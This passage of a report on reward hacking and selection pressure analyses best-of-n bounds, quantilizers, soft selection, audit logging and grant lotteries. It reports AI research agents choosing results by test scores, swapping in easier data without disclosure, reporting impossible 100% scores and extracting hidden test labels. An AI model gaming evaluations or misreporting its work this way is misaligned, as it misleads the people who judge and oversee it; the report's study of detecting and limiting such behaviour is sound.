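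If a second measurement is trustworthy enough to stop the search and takes about as much work as the proxy, selecting on it directly is usually better, as it was when Toledo and colleagues chose among finished programs by their test scores.

Often the better measurement takes too much computing or work to use on every candidate. In molecule design, physical simulation is generally accurate but can take a lot of computing, according to *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design*. Carrying out a research idea, as people did in the Stanford study, can take weeks. A developer who can't use the better measurement on 1,000 candidates might be able to use it at 20 checkpoints during the search.

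The other reason is wear. Bertran and colleagues use a bound that depends on N, the number of different candidates that the held-out answers could have led the process to return. With 95% probability, the held-out accuracy of the returned candidate is wrong by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(40N)}{2n}}.$$

Suppose a search saves 20 checkpoints without seeing any held-out results, and the developer then picks the best one on 5,000 held-out examples. N is 20, and the error is at most 2.6 percentage points. If the search instead learns after each of 1,000 experiments whether that experiment set a held-out record, and 20 of them do, N is about 10⁴⁰ and the bound rises to 9.8 points. Full numerical scores would reveal even more. These bounds are worst cases, and the actual errors were below 2 points in Bertran and colleagues' one-bit runs on classification tasks. But the guarantee is much stronger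 when the developer uses the same data only to choose a stopping point.

Because the developer saves checkpoints, the search doesn't have to stop at the first dip in the held-out score, which may be noise. It can run a little longer, which uses some extra computing time, and the developer can go back to the best checkpoint if the decline continues. Choosing that checkpoint is still a mild form of selection on the held-out score, so its score will be slightly too high. Reporting how good the result is therefore requires another measurement that played no part in these decisions.

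## What has to be counted for a limit to bind?

A rule such as "compare at most ten candidates" limits selection pressure only if those ten are ordinary output from the generator, and often they aren't. A pipeline may already have dropped its weaker ideas, run each method with many random seeds, started from an earlier winner, borrowed from a parallel team or trained its generator on the proxy. Each of these steps favours high-scoring work, but a count of the final candidates leaves them out.

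Filters are the simplest example. Suppose a language model grades 1,000 ideas, and the pipeline passes on the ten with the highest grades and then picks the top one. Best-of-1,000 would pick the same idea, so the KL divergence is 5.9 nats, but the developer could truthfully report a choice among ten finalists, which suggests only 1.4 nats. Some filters are part of the evaluator. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Akhbari describes, drops weak programs after a quick test and runs the full evaluation only on the rest, so a count of full evaluations would be too low. A filter that ignores the proxy, such as one that removes duplicates, doesn't add pressure in this way.

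### Adding up the rounds

A pipeline with enough money for 100 evaluations can compare 100 candidates in one round or ten candidates in each of ten rounds. With ten rounds, the strength of selection depends on what happens to each round's winner.

| What happens to the winners of ten rounds of ten | KL divergence of the result (nats) | Single pool with the same divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Each round starts afresh, and the pipeline returns the last winner | 1.4 | 10 |
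| Each round starts afresh, and the pipeline returns the best of the ten winners | 3.6 | 100 |
| Each winner seeds the next round | up to 14.0 | about 3.4 million |

Best-of-100 makes no output more than 100 times as likely as it was without selection, and best-of-ten makes none more than ten times as likely. When each winner seeds the next round, these factors multiply, so ten rounds can make a particular line of descent up to ten billion times as likely. KL divergence is an average of the logarithms of such factors, so the rounds add:

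$$\mathrm{KL} \le \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\ln n_k - \frac{n_k-1}{n_k}\right),$$

where n_k is the number of candidates in round k. The comparison is with a candidate that went through the same number of revisions without any selection. The sum is an upper limit because later revisions may erase what earlier rounds selected for.

The 14.0 nats can correspond to a very large effect. Suppose every revision changes a candidate's score by a random amount, drawn each time from the same bell curve. After ten rounds of picking the best of ten, the final winner scores about 4.9 standard deviations above the average candidate revised ten times without selection. To match that in a single choice, a developer would have to compare about a million candidates, each already revised ten times. Real searches gain less because improvements get harder to find.

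Capping the size of each round can increase the total selection pressure. With 100 evaluations, twenty rounds of five can add up to 16.2 nats, more than any other equal division. A developer who keeps to a limit of five candidates per round but uses all 100 evaluations may therefore select much harder than one who compares all 100 candidates at once.

Akhbari argues that the total number of candidates evaluated is what matters in an evolutionary search, so spreading a budget over more generations need not reduce the risk. That is the right count for exploits that turn up by chance. For example, the earlier 9.5% chance of finding a one-in-1,000 exploit among 100 candidates stays the same however the developer divides them into rounds.

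The total number of evaluations understates selection pressure when a search can build an exploit out of parts. Suppose an exploit needs three changes to a program, each of which appears in one new candidate in ten and raises the score by itself. One fresh candidate in 1,000 has all three, so a single round of 99 candidates finds the exploit about 9% of the time. Three rounds of 33, each starting from the previous winner, find it at least 91% of the time. The total overstates selection pressure when every round starts afresh and the pipeline returns only the last round's winner. A limit on a step-by-step search therefore has to cover both the total number of evaluations and the number of rounds that led to the winner.

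### Private versions on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard that ranks AI models by having people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score, so visitors to the leaderboard wouldn't see the other versions. They sampled the site's comparisons from January to March 2025 and identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4, and ten from Google. Including Arena's separate vision leaderboard raised Meta's total to 43.

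The researchers also submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. The researchers then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. It adds that any company may submit as many private versions as the site has room for. The point about noise is correct but doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes the higher of two noisy scores gains from the noise. If these are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points. The best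 of 27 identical models would then score just over 20 points too high on average, which is more than the gap between the two copies, which had four models ranked between them.

Versions also differ in quality, so choosing among them brings some real improvement along with the luck. Singh and colleagues simulated the combined effect but reported it inconsistently, as a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions in one place and about 100 points from ten in another. Their evidence that the practice existed is much stronger than their estimate of its effect.

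Private testing also gives companies material to train on. When the researchers tested three versions instead of one, they collected 19.4% of the site's prompts, up from 5.9%. In a separate experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a closely related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. Testing extra versions can therefore improve the next generation's scores even if the company discards all of them.

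Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score permanently and limiting private testing, for example to three versions at a time per company. Publishing the scores would show how many versions the winner had beaten. The limit of three is weaker because it doesn't cap the total, so a company that replaced all three every month would test 36 in a year. Arena's policy, last updated in April 2026, requires companies to confirm in writing that they will release the same model they tested (Arena, 2026). This stops a company from releasing a different model under the winner's score, but it doesn't limit how many versions the winner competed against.

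### Test scores that guide the choice

Research papers can hide selection in the same way. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that run experiments and write papers about them. The researchers checked whether these systems choose which result to report by looking at the test set, which should play no part in the choice.

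From each of 20 projects, the researchers took five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate on training and validation data appeared to be the worst on test data. Each system chose among the five 200 times with the original test scores and 200 times with the reversed ones.

| System | Test scores | Chose the best on training and validation | Chose the worst on training and validation |
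|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Original | 78.5% | 1.0% |
| Agent Laboratory | Reversed | 43.5% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Original | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Reversed | 31.5% | 49.0% |

Only the test scores had changed, so both systems must have been using them, and The AI Scientist v2 relied on them more heavily. If a paper then reports the chosen method's test score as a held-out evaluation, it presents the best of five scores as if it were the only one. The experiment doesn't show how much this inflates real results, because real test and validation scores rarely disagree so sharply.

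Both systems also sometimes replaced the test data. In one set of experiments, the researchers gave a fifth of the test examples wrong labels, so no honest method should have scored much above 80%. The AI Scientist v2 twice reported 100%. It had often used a small part of the data or made up a new dataset, and the finished paper did not always disclose this. Counting candidates is of little use if some of them were scored on easier data.

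Luo and colleagues then had a language model look for hidden selection on test scores. It caught 32% of cases when given only the paper and 67% when also given the logs and code, with similar false alarm rates (25% and 27%). Logs help, but a reviewer who relies on a language model to read them would still miss about a third of the cases.

### Nine agents, many seeds and one test set

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the Anthropic experiment behind the tricks that Akhbari lists. Nine Claude agents trained a strong model on a weaker model's labels. Their score was the fraction of the performance gap they closed between the weak model and the same strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about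 $18,000.

A server held the correct test labels and scored the agents' predictions, with no limit on submissions. In the most extreme case, an agent trained a model with many random seeds, kept the version with the best test score, used it to train the next generation of models and repeated the process. Choosing the best of 16 seeds adds about 1.8 standard deviations of seed noise to a score without any new idea. When the lucky model also trains its successors, they may inherit whatever made it fit those test examples. A record that listed one method per generation would not show how many seeds were tried or that the test score was used to choose among them.

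Limits on submissions suppressed the tricks only when the researchers allowed about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Under any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully and still found the same tricks. For example, they could extract hidden labels by asking about only the five examples they were least sure of.

The agents also shared their findings and code. If each had been allowed 100 submissions, the team would have had 900, and every agent could have started from the best work of the other eight. A limit on each agent would therefore have restricted the team very little.

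It's unclear how much of the 0.97 came from this selection. The top method also worked on separate mathematics and coding datasets, so the score was not all luck. Another leading method, which scored 0.78, improved a production-scale model by only 0.5 points, which is within noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out the larger model's judgements properly, so the small gain is weak evidence of overoptimization.

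### Selection inside the generator

Selection is hardest to count when a developer trains the generator on a research-value proxy. In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a reward model to predict which of five citation classes a computer science idea belongs to. It predicted the correct class 48.0% of the time and was within one class 90.6% of the time. They then trained a generator to score well on the reward model. The generator proposed four ideas for each research goal, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. One pass through the 34,990 training goals would mean scoring about 140,000 ideas.

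Three language models judged the generator's ideas against those in real papers with the same goals. The share of ideas that a majority rated impactful rose from 30.7% before training to 51.7% after. The share rose for every judge, but the levels differed widely. One judge's share went from 3.5% to 19.9%, and another's from 52.6% to 81.8%. Nobody carried out the ideas, so these figures don't measure true value directly.

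One idea that the paper presents as a success contains a possible exploit. It claims that a proposed system for detecting fake faces achieves state-of-the-art performance on two benchmarks, although nobody had built the system. The paper credits the idea's technical detail for the favourable verdict, so the false claim may not have mattered. But Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), who trained generators in *TIGER* to match individual researchers' preferences, warn that such training can reward unsupported claims of completed experiments. They penalize these claims and have another model rewrite each idea in neutral language before scoring it.

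Tong and colleagues trained an idea generator using a citation judge. Three language-model judges then preferred the trained generator's ideas to the original's in 81.5% of comparisons. If these three judges had picked the best of n ideas from the original generator, their pick would have beaten another of its ideas n/(n + 1) of the time. One idea from the trained generator therefore did about as well with them as the best of four or five from the original. The selection pressure on the citation judge was probably greater, because that judge was the one used in training.

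A limit on n cannot undo this. If a pipeline takes the best of n ideas from a trained generator, the divergence from the original generator is

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{total}} = \mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} + \mathbb{E}_{\text{winners}}\left[\ln\frac{p_{\text{trained}}}{p_{\text{original}}}\right],$$

where p is the probability that each version of the generator gives to an idea. With n = 1 the first term is zero, but the second remains. If training has made exploits as common as one in ten, as in an earlier example, a single idea from the trained generator is slightly more likely to be an exploit than the best of 100 from an original that produced them one time in 1,000. A KL penalty during training keeps the second term smaller, but only a return to the original generator removes it altogether.

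### What a pipeline has to log

To show that it has kept to a limit, a developer needs a record of the candidates that lost as well as the one that won.

| Source of selection pressure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Earlier filters | Every idea generated, with its score and the rule that removed it |
| Repeated seeds | Every run of every method, including failed runs, and the exact data behind each score |
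| Successive generations | Each candidate's parents, and how many others each parent competed against |
| Parallel teams | One shared count of evaluations, and which findings or code passed between teams |
| Training on the proxy | The original generator, the rewards used in training, and the probability of each returned idea under both versions |

Akhbari's scheme for recording a run covers much of this. Each step's entry includes which agent acted, what that agent did and saw, and what the shared and private memory contained. But each record covers only one run, so a developer also has to keep the records of abandoned runs. Otherwise a pipeline could run 50 searches and submit a complete, accurate log of only the best one.

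The agents should not be able to edit the log. Wen and colleagues kept theirs outside the agents' working environment so that no agent could delete it by accident. The evaluator is a good place to count submissions, because every official score passes through it. Counting there misses private trials that agents score on their own data, but computing records can reveal these. Training a model took less than two hours in Wen and colleagues' experiment, so 800 hours left time for at least 400 training runs. A log showing only 50 runs would have left most of that time unexplained.

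Training records need to cover earlier projects as well as the current one. Wen and colleagues suggest using logs of successes and failures to train future agents, and if that training rewards high scores, selection from old projects will carry over into new ones. A developer who rents a generator from another company usually can't see how it was trained, and so can promise only to limit the selection applied after delivery.

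## Does choosing at random among good candidates help?

Choosing at random among good candidates helps if exploits are rare in the generator's output, though only slightly more than a well-chosen limit on best-of-n would. Its main advantage is that enlarging the pool doesn't make choosing an exploit more likely. If the pipeline draws at random from the top 1% of scores, the chance is the same for a pool of 1,000 as for a pool of 100,000.

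### What a quantilizer guarantees

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer* as a safer alternative to agents that always take the highest-scoring action. A quantilizer ranks the generator's outputs by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, presents it as a formal version of satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough.

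The guarantee has a short proof. Let p(x) be the probability that the generator produces candidate x, and Q(x) the probability that the quantilizer returns it. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction q and scales up the remaining probabilities until they sum to 1, so Q(x) is never more than p(x)/q. If x does harm h(x), which is zero or more, and the generator's unselected output does an average harm of c, then

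$$\sum_x Q(x)\,h(x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_x p(x)\,h(x) \;=\; \frac{c}{q}.$$

Drawing from the top 10% therefore does at most ten times as much harm as using the generator's output without selection, and drawing from the top 1% does at most 100 times as much. The proof makes no assumption about the proxy, so the guarantee holds even if the proxy rewards harm. The developer also doesn't need to know which candidates are harmful.

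Taylor also proved that no other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher average proxy score. If a rule made some candidate more than 1/q times as likely as the generator does, the guarantee would fail if all of the generator's harm came from that candidate. Each candidate's probability is therefore capped at p(x)/q, and the highest-scoring rule gives the best-scoring candidates that maximum until the total probability reaches 1. The LessWrong post *When to use quantilization* points out that varying q gives the best available trade-offs between the proxy score and the guarantee.

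The guarantee is only useful if c is small, so the generator has to be fairly safe before any selection. Harm must also be counted separately from benefit. Suppose one idea in 1,000 is an overlooked breakthrough worth 100 and one in 1,000 is a disaster worth −100. Without selection, they cancel out on average. But if the proxy ranks the disasters in the top 1% and the breakthroughs outside it, a random draw from the top 1% loses 10 on average.

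Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, calculated how much a proxy's underrating of candidates weakens the guarantee when a developer knows only the net average. If the proxy can underrate a candidate by up to b, the guaranteed value falls by b(1 − q)/q, which is 99b for a draw from the top 1%. If the underrating has no limit, the guarantee disappears. Research proxies do underrate good work, so a developer should estimate the harm directly.

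Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor proxies. In one, a robot was supposed to hop forwards but the proxy rewarded leaning forwards. The quantilizers learned to imitate the human demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. On all three tasks they did better than agents trained to maximize the proxy, which exploited it. Compared with imitating all the demonstrations, imitating the top 1% worked much better for the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied. The quantilizers may have done worse because they had fewer examples to learn from, since the top quarter of the pinball games was only 95 games. A research pipeline that picks from finished candidates would not have that problem.

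### Comparison with best-of-n

In the earlier example, one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit that outscores every ordinary candidate and is worth −1. The table below compares best-of-n with draws from a very large pool at about the same risk.

| Selection rule | Chance of choosing an exploit | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 1.0% | 1.07 |
| Random draw from the top 10% | 1.0% | 1.22 |
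| Best-of-100 | 9.5% | 1.51 |
| Random draw from the top 1% | 10% | 1.62 |

The quantilizer does better than best-of-10 because it picks from the generator's top 10% more reliably at the same worst-case risk. Best-of-10 and the quantilizer, which draws at random from the top 10%, can each make an exploit ten times as likely as in unselected output. Best-of-10 makes only the very highest scorers ten times as likely, while a candidate at the 90th percentile becomes about four times as likely. In 35% of pools, none of the ten candidates is in the top 10%, so best-of-10 picks a fairly ordinary one. The quantilizer makes every candidate in the top 10% ten times as likely and never picks anything below it.

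Choosing at random from the top 10% requires a larger pool, because the pipeline has to estimate where the top 10% begins. With only ten candidates, the top 10% is a single candidate, so the rule is the same as best-of-10. Drawing from the top two of 20 raises expected true value from 1.07 to 1.14, and drawing from the top ten of 100 raises it to 1.20. Getting most of the benefit therefore takes about ten times as many candidates as best-of-n at the same risk. That is practical when a language model grades short proposals, but not when each candidate is a week-long experiment.

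If both rules use their best settings, the gain is small. A draw from about the top 1.2% gives 1.62, compared with 1.51 for best-of-90. The quantilizer helps much more when a developer has already generated too many candidates. With a pool of 1,000, best-of-n gives 0.21 and a draw from the top ten gives 1.60. In the earlier example of an exploit that appears once in 100,000 candidates and does 100 standard deviations of harm, taking the best of 10,000 gave about −7, while a draw from the top 1% of the same pool gives about 1.8.

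This protection gives up some value when there are no exploits, because the best of 1,000 candidates is then worth 2.29 and a random draw from the top ten is worth 1.87. Drawing at random also makes sense only if it is impractical to examine the finalists. Otherwise, the pipeline should use the proxy to make a shortlist and a better measurement to choose from it, as the top-three results on MLE-bench suggested. Research funders who hold partial lotteries don't have a better measurement, because their reviewers have already told them as much as they can.

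Sriraman and Block proposed a variant of best-of-n that is effectively a quantilizer. It generates N candidates and picks one at random from the top N/M, so no candidate becomes more than about M times as likely as it would be without selection, however large N is. Its pick scores higher on the proxy than a random candidate with probability close to 1 − 1/(2M), or 95% for M = 10. Best-of-n needs 19 candidates to reach 95%, and it is then nearly twice as likely to choose a rare exploit. Sriraman and Block nevertheless expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice wherever developers can tune it, because M needs tuning too.

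### Soft best-of-n and best-of-Poisson

A quantilizer treats the top fraction as equal and ignores the rest. *Soft best-of-n* changes the odds gradually. It generates n candidates and picks candidate i with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda u_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\lambda u_j}},$$

where u is the candidate's score and λ sets how sharply the rule favours high scores. With λ = 0 the choice is completely random, and as λ grows the rule approaches best-of-n.

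How often soft best-of-n picks an exploit depends heavily on the scale of the scores. Suppose a pool of 1,000 candidates contains one exploit, which scores ten standard deviations above the average. With λ = 1 and scores in standard deviations, soft best-of-n picks the exploit about 93% of the time. If the pipeline first converts scores to percentiles between 0 and 1, the exploit's lead over the runner-up becomes tiny, and even with λ = 10 the rule picks it only 1% of the time. A developer worried about occasional enormous scores, such as the speed-up from a bug that skips the computation, should use percentiles.

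Khalaf and colleagues introduced a related rule, *best-of-Poisson*, which draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, generates that many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. For a given KL divergence, multiplying each candidate's probability by a factor proportional to e^(λu) gives the highest possible average percentile. Best-of-Poisson comes within 0.007 nats of this optimum using an average of μ + 1 candidates, whereas soft best-of-n needs a large pool to get close.

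In this table, each rule's pick has an average proxy percentile of 90.

| Selection rule | Largest increase in any candidate's probability | KL divergence (nats) | Candidates generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the top 20% | 5 times | 1.61 | Large pool |
| Best-of-9 | 9 times | 1.31 | 9 |
| Best-of-Poisson, μ = 8.9 | 9.9 times | 1.30 | 9.9 on average |
| Soft best-of-n, λ = 10 | 10 times | 1.30 | Large pool |

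The quantilizer has the highest KL divergence but is the least likely to pick a rare exploit. This is possible because KL divergence is an average over all candidates, while the danger from an exploit depends on how much selection raises that one candidate's probability. Soft best-of-n and best-of-Poisson do best on KL divergence, but on percentile scores they behave almost exactly like best-of-n with a moderate n. They mainly make the strength of selection easier to adjust, and soft best-of-n also lets a developer reduce it after generating the pool.

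Softer selection, meaning a more random choice among candidates, works better when the proxy is worse. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) shows this in a simplified mathematical model where the judge's weights differ from the true ones. For a fixed number of candidates, prediction error is lowest at an intermediate level of randomness, because too little amplifies the judge's mistakes and too much discards useful information in its scores.

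### Tuning the randomness

HedgeTune, the procedure from Khalaf and colleagues that can choose n for best-of-n, can also choose λ or μ from the same kind of sample. For soft best-of-n, it converts the scores to percentiles, simulates many pools and looks for the λ at which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{pools}}\left[\operatorname{Cov}(\text{true value},\ \text{proxy percentile})\right] = 0.$$

The covariance between score and value weights each candidate in a pool by its chance of selection. Sharper selection helps while this covariance is positive, because the better-scoring candidates among the likely picks also tend to be worth more, but it does harm once the covariance turns negative.

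Khalaf and colleagues' theorem predicts that true value has a single peak if it rises with the score among the worst candidates and falls with it among the best. As explained earlier, the claim that there is at most one turn is too broad. The condition on the worst candidates is also of little use, because it concerns selection weaker than n = 1, and a peak there would mean that even choosing between two candidates does harm. The condition on the best candidates is sound for best-of-n. If true value changes smoothly with the score and is falling at the very top, best-of-n must eventually do worse as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues say that their guarantee of a peak does not cover soft best-of-n, and that searching for the best λ can be numerically unstable.

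In an experiment with 60,000 answers to one prompt, they measured how often the chosen answer was clearly better than a random one. When the proxy misjudged only the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ improved on plain best-of-n by about 10% once n reached about 50. They then trained small proxy models on a larger model's judgments and applied them to 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. In runs where true value rose and then fell under best-of-n, tuned soft best-of-n matched the peak and then stayed nearly level as n grew. When the proxy was misleading from the start, the best setting was λ = 0, which makes the choice completely random.

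Tuned soft selection prevented the decline but did not reach a higher peak. A developer with enough true values to tune λ could instead have used them to choose n, and so generated fewer candidates.

### A test on robots

Khattar and colleagues also tested soft selection in the November 2026 robotics study mentioned earlier, on actions that a simulated robot then carried out. The controller proposed 75 movements at a time, and a flawed simulator scored them for safety and progress. The researchers tried three flaws: an arm that responded too weakly, an arm that responded too strongly, and random errors in the predicted positions of objects. Each setting had 600 attempts, ten on each of 60 tasks. Safe completion means the robot finished the task without breaking a safety rule.

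| Flaw in the simulator | Safe completion, top scorer | Safe completion, soft selection | Rule violations, top scorer | Rule violations, soft selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Errors in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

Without any selection, the robot completed 43.8% of attempts safely and broke a rule in 10.3%. The table shows a different sharpness for each flaw (16, 8 and 2, from top to bottom). No single setting was best on both measures under every flaw. The softest setting, 0.5, lost most of the gain under the two arm flaws. The researchers call the benefit modest.

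Even that may slightly overstate the benefit. If the attempts are independent, the gains in safe completion for the two arm flaws are only about 1.5 standard errors each. The researchers also tried four levels of sharpness, so the best result is probably partly luck. With these two flaws, soft selection completed more tasks safely than taking the top scorer from an accurate simulator, which safely completed 49.8%. This could be chance, but the accurate simulator also looks only five steps ahead, so its score is still a proxy for finishing the task.

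The researchers also tried changing how the score combined safety and progress. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) calibrates the weights given to several reward models to make selection harder to exploit, and the researchers followed this approach. On the group of tasks where large pools had done most visible harm, soft selection completed 43 of 50 attempts safely with calibrated weights, compared with 34 with the original weights. Across all the tasks not used for calibration, however, the calibrated weights helped slightly when the arm responded too strongly, but reduced safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8% when it responded too weakly. When object positions were wrong, the calibration gave safety no weight, and both safe completion and violations rose.

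When a flawed simulator predicts that an unsafe movement is safe, no selection rule based on its scores can identify the mistake, though a random draw can make such choices less frequent. The researchers counted decisions in which the simulator predicted no violation but the chosen movement caused one. When the simulator had errors in object positions, a rule that rejected every movement predicted to be unsafe still allowed 95 such choices with five candidates and 161 with 75.

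### Where the guarantee fails

The most serious weakness is that the guarantee is relative to the generator. MIRI acknowledges that a quantilizer depends strongly on the distribution it draws from. Training the generator on the proxy, as described earlier, can make exploits common before any selection. If one candidate in ten is an exploit, the top 10% may all be exploits. In the running example, the best choice is then to draw from about the top 40%. This is worth 0.33, more than the 0.17 from best-of-three, but one draw in four is an exploit.

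A developer can use a version of the generator from before training on the proxy and check a sample of its unselected output for exploits. The sample has to be large. Finding no exploits in 2,000 outputs can't rule out an exploit rate of 0.15%, and at that rate a draw from the top 1% would pick an exploit up to 15% of the time. A draw from the top 10% would pick one up to 1.5% of the time.

Risk accumulates over repeated draws. If a pipeline makes ten separate choices, each with a 1% chance of picking an exploit, it has a 9.6% chance of picking at least one. The guarantee still holds as long as the harms add up, because the total expected harm is at most 1/q times that of ten unselected candidates.

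The risk is much greater when each choice builds on the last, because the increases in probability multiply, as they do for best-of-n. Three rounds of drawing from the top 10% can make a particular result 1,000 times as likely. For example, the earlier exploit needs three changes to a program, each found in one new candidate in ten. If candidates with the next change make up the top 10% in every round, three rounds of quantilizing always find the exploit. It is safer to run many searches through all three rounds without selection, rank only the finished programs, and draw once from the top 10%. This keeps the exploit's chance at 1%, but it gives up the benefit of building on good intermediate results, which is the reason to search step by step.

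Choosing at random also fails when exploits fill the top of the ranking. In the running example, a random draw from the top 0.1% picks an exploit every time. This also happened in Smith's evolutionary searches, where nearly all the final programs scored about 1.0 on the proxy and did badly on real DNA. Drawing at random among them would have returned a bad program almost as reliably as taking the top scorer.

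If exploits reliably outscore honest work, a pipeline can discard the highest-scoring candidates instead. In the running example, dropping the top 0.2% and drawing from the rest of the top 1% removes every exploit and raises expected true value from 1.62 to 1.85. This works only if the developer knows roughly how common exploits are and where they rank. In research, the discarded candidates might also include the best ideas, so someone should examine them before the pipeline discards them.

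## What have partial lotteries for research grants shown?

Partial lotteries can bring in more applicants and a more varied group of winners, and most applicants seem to accept them. But no trial has yet compared the value of research funded by lottery with the value of the research reviewers would have chosen. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany came closest, finding that projects chosen by lot led to publications and patents about as often as projects chosen by a jury, but this comparison doesn't measure how valuable the research was.

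### Two ways to use chance

More than a dozen funders have used or tested a partial lottery, with 11 new cases since 2022 (冯, *基金申请书难分高下，多国采用“抽签”打破评审僵局*, 2026). Many set a quality threshold and draw lots among all the proposals that pass. New Zealand's Health Research Council has done this since 2013 for its Explorer grants, worth NZ$150,000 each. The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, adopted the same design in 2022 for grants of up to £10,000. About 60% of its applications pass the threshold. In April 2025 the Academy extended the trial to 2028 (British Academy, *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases*, 2025).

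The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) draws lots only among proposals that are too close to rank. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, set out the method. Panel members score proposals from 1 to 6. The model treats the score that member j gives proposal i as a draw from a normal distribution with mean

$$\bar{y} + \theta_i + \lambda_{ij},$$

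where ȳ is the average score of all proposals, θ_i is the quality of proposal i relative to that average, and λ_ij reflects how strict or generous member j is. A 4 from a harsh reviewer therefore counts for more than a 4 from a lenient one.

The model then gives each proposal an expected rank,

$$\mathrm{ER}_i = 1 + \sum_{k \neq i} \Pr(\theta_i \le \theta_k),$$

which adds up the chances that each rival is at least as good. A proposal that certainly beats all but two rivals, and has an even chance against each of those two, has an expected rank of 2.

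The provisional funding line is the expected rank of the last proposal the budget covers. Each proposal gets a 50% credible interval, a range that has a 50% chance of containing its true rank. The SNSF funds proposals whose interval lies entirely above the line, rejects those whose interval lies entirely below it, and draws lots among the rest. Heyard and colleagues applied this to a fellowship call from February 2020. Three of the five panels would have needed no draw, and the other two would each have drawn two winners from four proposals.

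They call the choice of 50% political, because it keeps the draws small. That choice also means the rule can reject a proposal outright when the model estimates nearly a one-in-four chance that the proposal belongs above the line.

Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, question the reasoning behind the Swiss draw. They prove that a funder who trusts a complete statistical model never needs a lottery to get the highest expected value. A lottery's expected value is an average over its possible outcomes, so at least one outcome is at least as good as that average.

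Their own argument for randomizing starts with a funder who doesn't trust any such model and has only a range of plausible quality for each proposal. If two ranges overlap, either proposal could be the better one. For a funder with k grants to give, their method, MERIT, picks the probability p_i of funding each proposal by solving

$$\max_{p}\ \min_{\sigma}\ \sum_i p_i\,\mathbf{1}[\sigma(i) \le k],$$

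where σ can be any ranking that the ranges allow. This maximizes the expected number of true top-k proposals that get funded under the worst possible ranking. Suppose there are ten proposals, three grants, and ranges that all overlap. If the funder picks three proposals outright, all three could be wrong. A random draw includes 0.9 of the true top three on average, whatever the ranking is.

Goldberg and colleagues also found that raising the budget can lower a proposal's chance of funding under the Swiss rule. On real data from 2020, going from 89 grants to 90 cut some proposals' chance from 75% to 52%. An extra grant moves the funding line, which can bring several more rivals into the draw. MERIT has the same flaw unless the funder accepts that its worst-case result may be worse. On the SNSF's data the two methods barely differ, since each puts less than 4% of proposals into a draw and gives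 them roughly even odds.

### How much value a draw gives up

The loss from drawing lots depends on how many proposals enter the draw. If scores and true value follow the normal model used earlier, with no exploits, the average true value of the funded proposals is proportional to their average score. The table shows what share of strict ranking's gain over an average application each lottery keeps.

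| Rule | Share of applications funded | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss style: fund the top 28%, then draw from the next 3.7% | 30% | 99.9% |
| Draw from the top 20% | 10% | 80% |
| Draw from the top 60% | 20% | 46% |

The size of the loss depends on how accurate the reviewers' scores are, although these percentages don't. If the scores are only weakly related to true value, a lottery loses little, and the reviewers' time it saves could be worth more. A draw from the top 60% is very wasteful when the scores are accurate.

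The Swiss draw loses almost nothing because it hardly reduces selection pressure. It would also do little to protect a pipeline in which some candidates score highly by exploiting the proxy, because it always funds the top scorers. A draw can make those candidates less likely to win only if it includes the top scorers, as a quantilizer's draw does.

### Do review scores predict results?

Reviewers agree least about proposals in the middle of the quality range. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement within the SNSF's fellowship panels was between 0.31 and 0.50 for the middle group of proposals. In another Swiss scheme, where panels scored every proposal, including the clearly strong and clearly weak ones, it was between 0.82 and 0.85. *Using lotteries to increase fairness and efficiency in research assessment* cites Australian data in which 9% of proposals were always funded, 61%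 were never funded, and the result for the other 29% depended on which reviewers they got.

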